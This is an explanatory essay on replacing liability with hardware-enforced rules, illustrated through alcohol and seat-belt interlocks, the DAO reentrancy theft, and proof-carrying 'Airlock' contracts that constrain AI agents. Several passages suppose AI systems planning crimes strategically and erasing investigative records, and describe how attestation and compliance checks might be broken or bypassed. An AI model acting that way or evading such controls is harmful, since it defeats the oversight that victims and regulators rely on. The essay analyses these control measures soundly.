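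### Why Omohundro expects liability to fail

Governments now rely heavily on liability to keep AI companies careful. People hurt by a product can sue, so the company has a financial reason to make it safe. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro calls this system problematic but workable for today's AI. Lawsuits can take years, and untrained jurors can be unpredictable. He thinks liability will become unworkable once AI systems are as capable as people.

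A victim has to know whom to sue. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can retrain one on a consumer graphics card. An attacker could use such a model against a company anonymously or make the attack look like someone else's work. A system that is good at breaking into computers could also erase the records that investigators need. Omohundro expects these systems to act strategically, so they might plan a crime with the investigation in mind. The probability of punishment, which Becker calls p, then falls towards zero.

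The fine may not deter the AI system either. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person liable for breaking a contract. Even if it did, a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to comply.

But the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable, and they have money and reputations to lose. Liability can therefore deter a company that runs a model on its own servers under its own name. Omohundro's argument is much more convincing for stolen models and models that anyone can copy.

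He also describes a partial remedy. Social media sites, email providers and drone makers could refuse any model or AI-generated content that lacked a signed record of its origin. Cloud companies could produce these records by storing a hash of each model and file made on their servers. Wherever the records were compulsory, the culprit would be more likely to be found, but only after the harm was done. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, he makes the same complaint about biology laboratory rules. Someone who breaks them may eventually face arrest or a fine, but the rules don't prevent the act.

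### What a device puts in place of the penalty

When a device enforces a rule, the offender has to pay to get around it. Call this cost b. If getting around the device is also illegal, someone will do it when:

g > b + p × f

Suppose it costs $5 million to bypass the safety check in a DNA synthesiser. An offender with only $2 million can't afford to try, though a fine would hardly deter them because they have so little to lose. A government or a very large company could easily find $5 million but might worry about a fine of $10 billion. Physical prevention and fines therefore work better together than either does alone.

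A published software flaw could also cut b from $5 million to almost nothing overnight, whereas a fine doesn't usually fail so suddenly.

A device also does harm when its rule is wrong. Suppose laboratories place 5 million legitimate DNA orders a year, the device's check wrongly refuses one in a thousand, and each refusal causes a delay that costs $2,000. The total is 5,000 × $2,000 = $10 million a year. If the check removes a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it is well worth having, because it prevents an average of $100 million of damage a year. If it only prevents $5 million a year of petty fraud, the laboratories would be better off without it.

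Some refusals can matter much more than the average one. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics. Such research may involve sequences that an automatic check would flag as dangerous, and a delay could cost far more than $2,000.

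### Breath tests that stop a car from starting

Alcohol ignition interlocks are probably the best-studied devices that enforce a law against an unwilling owner. The driver blows into a sensor, and the car won't start if the reading is too high. Courts and licensing authorities usually require them after a conviction for drink-driving.

In a 1990s trial in Maryland, researchers randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders to an interlock programme or to the usual treatment. Those in the programme were about 65% less likely to commit another alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year. A 2011 review of 15 studies, led by Randy Elder, found that repeat arrests fell by a median of 67% while the devices were fitted. After the devices were removed, repeat arrests returned to about the same rate as among offenders who had never had one.

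These effects are large, but the interlock evidently prevented the offence without changing the driver's habits, so an authority that wants the benefit to last has to leave the device in the car. This matters less for a compliant GPU, whose check would be permanent, but an owner who later obtained ordinary chips would probably go back to the forbidden work.

A driver can get around an interlock by borrowing another car or asking a sober friend to blow into the sensor, which may help explain the remaining third of offences. Many interlocks therefore require further tests during the journey, and some include a camera. If the driver fails one of these tests, the device records the failure and sets off the horn or lights, but it doesn't stop the engine, because a sudden loss of power in traffic is dangerous. The law also has to punish tampering, and some offenders avoid the device by giving up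 their licence or saying that they have no car.

### The seat-belt interlock that Congress abolished

American regulators tried a similar device on the general public. Most cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Observers found that roughly 60% of drivers in these cars wore a belt, about twice the proportion in the previous year's models.

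Drivers hated the interlock. The sensor under the passenger seat could not distinguish a person from a dog or a heavy bag of shopping, so a car might not start until the driver fastened the passenger belt. Many people disconnected the system or left the belt fastened behind them. In October 1974, Congress prohibited the regulator from requiring interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

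In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts, and other states followed. The fines are usually small, but more than 90% of Americans in front seats now wear a belt. Decades of publicity and better-designed belts also helped, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a weak sanction can succeed where physical prevention has failed.

The alcohol interlock survived because it inconvenienced people whom a court had already found dangerous to others, whereas the seat-belt interlock inconvenienced millions of innocent people for their own good. DJI's flight bans similarly inconvenienced honest drone operators. A compliant GPU would affect far fewer owners than a car interlock would, but some of them are among the world's richest companies and could lobby hard against it.

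### The theft that followed the code

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in spring 2016. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker began to drain the fund. In simplified form, the code for withdrawals did three things:

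1. It looked up how much the investor was owed.
2. It sent that amount.
3. It reduced the investor's balance to zero.

The recipient of the money could be a program that ran as soon as the money arrived. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the third step updated the balance. If the balance was 100, the code read 100 every time, so twenty requests, each made before the previous one finished, would extract 2,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

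Every computer on the network executed the contract exactly as written. Someone who claimed to be the attacker published a letter saying that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Most users disagreed, and in July they adopted a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the money to an account from which investors could recover it. A minority thought that nobody should be able to overrule the code and kept using the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

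Requiring a proof might well have prevented the theft. The rule that no investor may withdraw more than the fund owes them is easy to state, and any attempt to prove that this code obeyed it would have failed. The DAO is therefore poor evidence against formal verification, and better evidence that people won't accept a contract's literal result when it is plainly unjust and they can change it.

Ethereum's users could reverse the theft because the stolen funds were entries in a ledger that they maintained together. Nobody could have reversed the release of a virus in the same way. A meta-contract that no one could overrule would have protected the thief, but a power to overrule it would itself need protection.

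### Law built into things

Legal scholars had discussed rules of this kind long before 2023. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture is the physical or technical design of the setting, which in a computer is its code. A government can regulate people indirectly by making companies change their code.

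Lessig worried that enforcing a rule through technology could hide who had made it. Citizens who dislike a statute can vote against the politicians who passed it, but users of a program that lacks an option may not realise that anyone decided to leave it out. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics. Lessig's worry applies to such hardware because its rules would feel like laws of physics to the owner, even though somebody chose them and could have chosen others.

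Edward Cheng was more enthusiastic in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006). He contrasted laws that forbid an act with "structural" laws that change the setting so that people are less able or less inclined to do it. He thought governments relied too much on prohibition, especially for common offences such as speeding, where the chance of punishment is tiny.

Tax withholding is an example of a structural rule that works. US employers report wages to the government and deduct tax from them in advance, and the Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages. For income that nobody else reports, the figure is about 55%. The employer's deduction prevents most evasion without any threat to the employee. An employee who has paid too much can claim a refund, so the rule is acceptable even if it is sometimes wrong.

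In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Michael Rich called measures that leave people practically unable to offend "impossibility structures" and considered a plan to put alcohol sensors in every new car. In 2021, Congress ordered the US road-safety regulator to write a standard for technology that would stop impaired people from driving new cars, but the regulator missed its November 2024 deadline.

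Some philosophers of law object that people deserve no moral credit for obeying a rule they can't break, and may get out of the habit of asking what is right. This is a serious objection to a society in which machines enforce every rule, but it has little weight against a lock on a smallpox virus, because people can develop morally without having the chance to start an epidemic.

### Necessity, discretion and disobedience

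Polinsky and Shavell mention somebody who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. If the food is worth $50 to its owner and the thief always pays a $50 fine, a starving hiker will take the food and pay, while someone who values a snack at $10 will leave it alone. In their model, this is the best result, because people break the rule only when they gain more than the owner loses. Under another rule they describe, the court would excuse the hiker completely, but it would first have to find out how much the hiker needed the food.

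A strong lock on the cabin would stop both people. A designer could add an exception that lets people act first and explain later, like an emergency exit that anyone can push open but that sounds an alarm. This works when abuse can do only limited harm, such as the loss of some food. With a DNA synthesiser, a single abuse could cause the catastrophe that the device was supposed to prevent. A pilot's override has the same weakness, since a hijacker can use it too.

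Officials' discretion is harder to reproduce in hardware. Omohundro told the podcast that the first rules in these devices would probably be existing human rules, rewritten so that machines can check them. But legislators write many rules expecting officials to overlook trivial breaches, and a speed limit would be much harsher if no car could exceed it. European law has required new cars to have speed-limiting assistance since July 2024, but the driver can override it. A regulator might let a company exceed a training limit by 0.1% to finish a harmless model, while a chip with a fixed limit would stop the job.

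A person who is fined can appeal and may get the money back. When a device refuses an action, its owner needs an appeal decided while the action would still be useful. The manufacturer could make the device report which condition failed, and an office could sign an exception if the refusal was a mistake. Omohundro wants people to define the rules but not make individual decisions. An appeals office would have people make those decisions again, though only in disputed cases.

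Physical prevention can also stop people from testing whether a law is just. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She became a plaintiff in the case that ended segregation on the city's buses. If the bus had made her refusal impossible, she could still have complained about the rule but not defied it.

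This is a strong argument against using such devices to enforce ordinary laws, but a weak one against using them for a short list of rules about pathogens or nuclear launches, since those rules leave people free to protest in every other way. Once the hardware is in place, though, a later government may be tempted to add to the list.

### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an October 2026 paper by Ciliberto and colleagues, applies prevention to agreements between private parties. An AI agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only access to the outside world. Before the agent sends a document, makes a payment or does anything else the contract covers, it must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract.

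The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Let v be what the agent can see, C(s) mean that state s meets the contract, and D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′ at any moment while it runs. The agent must prove, for all states s and s′:

if View(s) = v and C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′)

The proof therefore has to cover everything the agent can't see and every result the model of the action allows. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise an action outside the model would pass automatically, because there would be no result s′ for which the statement could be false.

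In the travel contract, the family allows the agent to spend up to €2,000. If the agent has already committed €900 and asks to book a room for up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, so no valid proof of compliance exists. Later the agent downloads a fake visa office email requesting the passport. The agent is deceived, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the approved consulate, so the Airlock sends nothing. If the passport had leaked, a court could have ordered compensation but could not have made the passport secret again.

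The contract also handles payment. The Airlock holds €300 for the travel agency and releases the money when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, so the family can't refuse to pay and the agency can't collect early. If the visa office refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. For a small contract between strangers in different countries, this could be much better than going to court.

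Prices and bookings can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must allow for a stated number of updates by the Airlock. If there are more, the request expires. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment, however malicious the agent is, and they have checked the argument in Lean. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

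The theorem depends on several assumptions about the world. If a booking site adds a €40 fee that the theorem's model leaves out, the records may show €2,000 while the family's bank account shows €2,040. The contract may also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. A judge could consider what the family obviously meant, but the Airlock can apply only the contract's written terms.

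Their response reintroduces liability. Before signing, the parties would list each remaining assumption, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. A booking site might promise to respect its price limit and pay compensation if it did not. Deposits or insurance could cover other losses.

Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties rely on attestation rather than the host's honesty. But AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology the researchers name for this, is one of those that TEE.fail broke, so for now the parties would be wise to choose a host they both trust.

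An unbreakable agreement can harm people outside it. Suppose two companies secretly agree to keep their prices high. Courts won't enforce the agreement, and each company has a reason to cheat by cutting its price. With an Airlock, each could make itself unable to cheat. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that credible commitments can support harmful cooperation and threats. They suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts, and accept that wider institutions should decide which agreements to allow.

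### Somebody still has to ban the other hardware

A compliant GPU restrains only its users, so anyone who can buy an ordinary GPU of similar power can ignore the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want governments to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a medicine. They describe the enforcement as fully automated, but nothing physical prevents a factory from making a chip without the check. The manufacturer complies for fear of a fine, the loss of its business or prison.

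Physical prevention therefore moves sanctions from many users to a few manufacturers. This can be a great improvement. Suppose a regulator can carry out 50 inspections a year, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, and the fine is $10 million:

| Who must obey | Inspections of each per year | Chance of detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users | 0.0005 on average | 0.025% | $2,500 |
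| 5 manufacturers | 10 | 99.9% | $9.99 million |

A large manufacturer can also pay a fine. It may have more to gain from breaking the rule, since illegal chips could bring in billions of dollars, but the regulator can raise the fine to match without exceeding the company's wealth.

The law would still have to cover users, though. Millions of ordinary GPUs are already in use, and a foreign factory may be outside the regulator's reach, so the government would have to control imports and perhaps ban the possession of large numbers of old chips. The Chip Security Act shows how much effort it can take just to find out where chips have gone. The government would also need to punish people who remove the check. American copyright law has had a similar rule since 1998. It generally forbids breaking the digital locks on films and software, even for some otherwise legal purposes, and officials consider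 new exceptions every three years.

Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that governments will use hardware to enforce their treaties. Prevention could be especially valuable for treaties, because no world police force can arrest a government that cheats. But a government with its own chip factories could still leave the treaty, and the other countries would have to respond with inspections, trade sanctions or force.

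Relying on a few manufacturers also makes it easier for them to influence the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that corporations are getting better at capturing their regulators. An established chip maker could support a specification that only its products met, then present the exclusion of competitors as a safety measure.

### Who controls the meta-contracts

The podcast's interviewer asked Omohundro how to prevent a totalitarian state from using the hardware to forbid almost everything. Omohundro replied that important contracts should have to satisfy meta-contracts, which would have to satisfy higher ones. Something like the US Constitution with its Bill of Rights would be at the top. He called these "initial thoughts" and agreed that the result would be bad if totalitarian forces took charge of the system.

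The direction of the proof matters here. Let P be the set of actions that the constitution permits and L the set that a new rule permits. To make sure that the new rule keeps every existing prohibition, the meta-contract can require a proof that:

L ⊆ P

This means that everything the new rule permits, the constitution permits too. But a rule that permits nothing at all also passes, because the empty set is part of every set. A tyrant could tighten the rule as far as he liked. To protect people's freedom, the constitution also has to list a set A of actions that nobody may forbid, and the meta-contract has to require:

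A ⊆ L ⊆ P

If A includes sending encrypted messages, a rule that permits only messages the state can read fails the check. The "baseline ruleset" in the flexHEG proposal has the same purpose. The device still couldn't stop a government from cutting off its electricity or arresting its owner.

Someone also has to write the rule in formal language, and people dispute the meaning of many words in constitutions. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that the Equal Protection Clause allowed racial segregation. In 1954 it decided that the same clause forbade segregation in public schools. Lawyers who had formalised the clause in 1896 would probably have built the earlier reading into the hardware. If officials could later change the formal version, the protection it gave would depend on who those officials were.

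A proof also can't show that the people holding the keys have a right to them. If a military government seized enough signing keys, its signatures would be as cryptographically valid as those of the elected government it replaced.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to stop relying on human guards, but tyrants also rely on guards, who sometimes refuse orders. On the night of 9 November 1989, the officer in charge of a crossing in the Berlin Wall opened it to the crowd without orders to do so. A gate that opened only for a valid signature would have stayed shut, because there would have been no guard for a crowd, or an AI system, to persuade.

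In the discussion of the project list, Omohundro described a possible long-term future in which people are free to do anything that doesn't harm other people or the infrastructure. Hardware would set absolute limits on the world's total computing power, on what AI systems could do by themselves and on destructive economic competition. Whoever defined "harm" would have enormous power. That power would be much less dangerous if the hardware could do only one narrow job. People who captured the keys to a chip that could only count operations might stop the world's large training runs, but they could not use the chip to read or censor anyone's messages.
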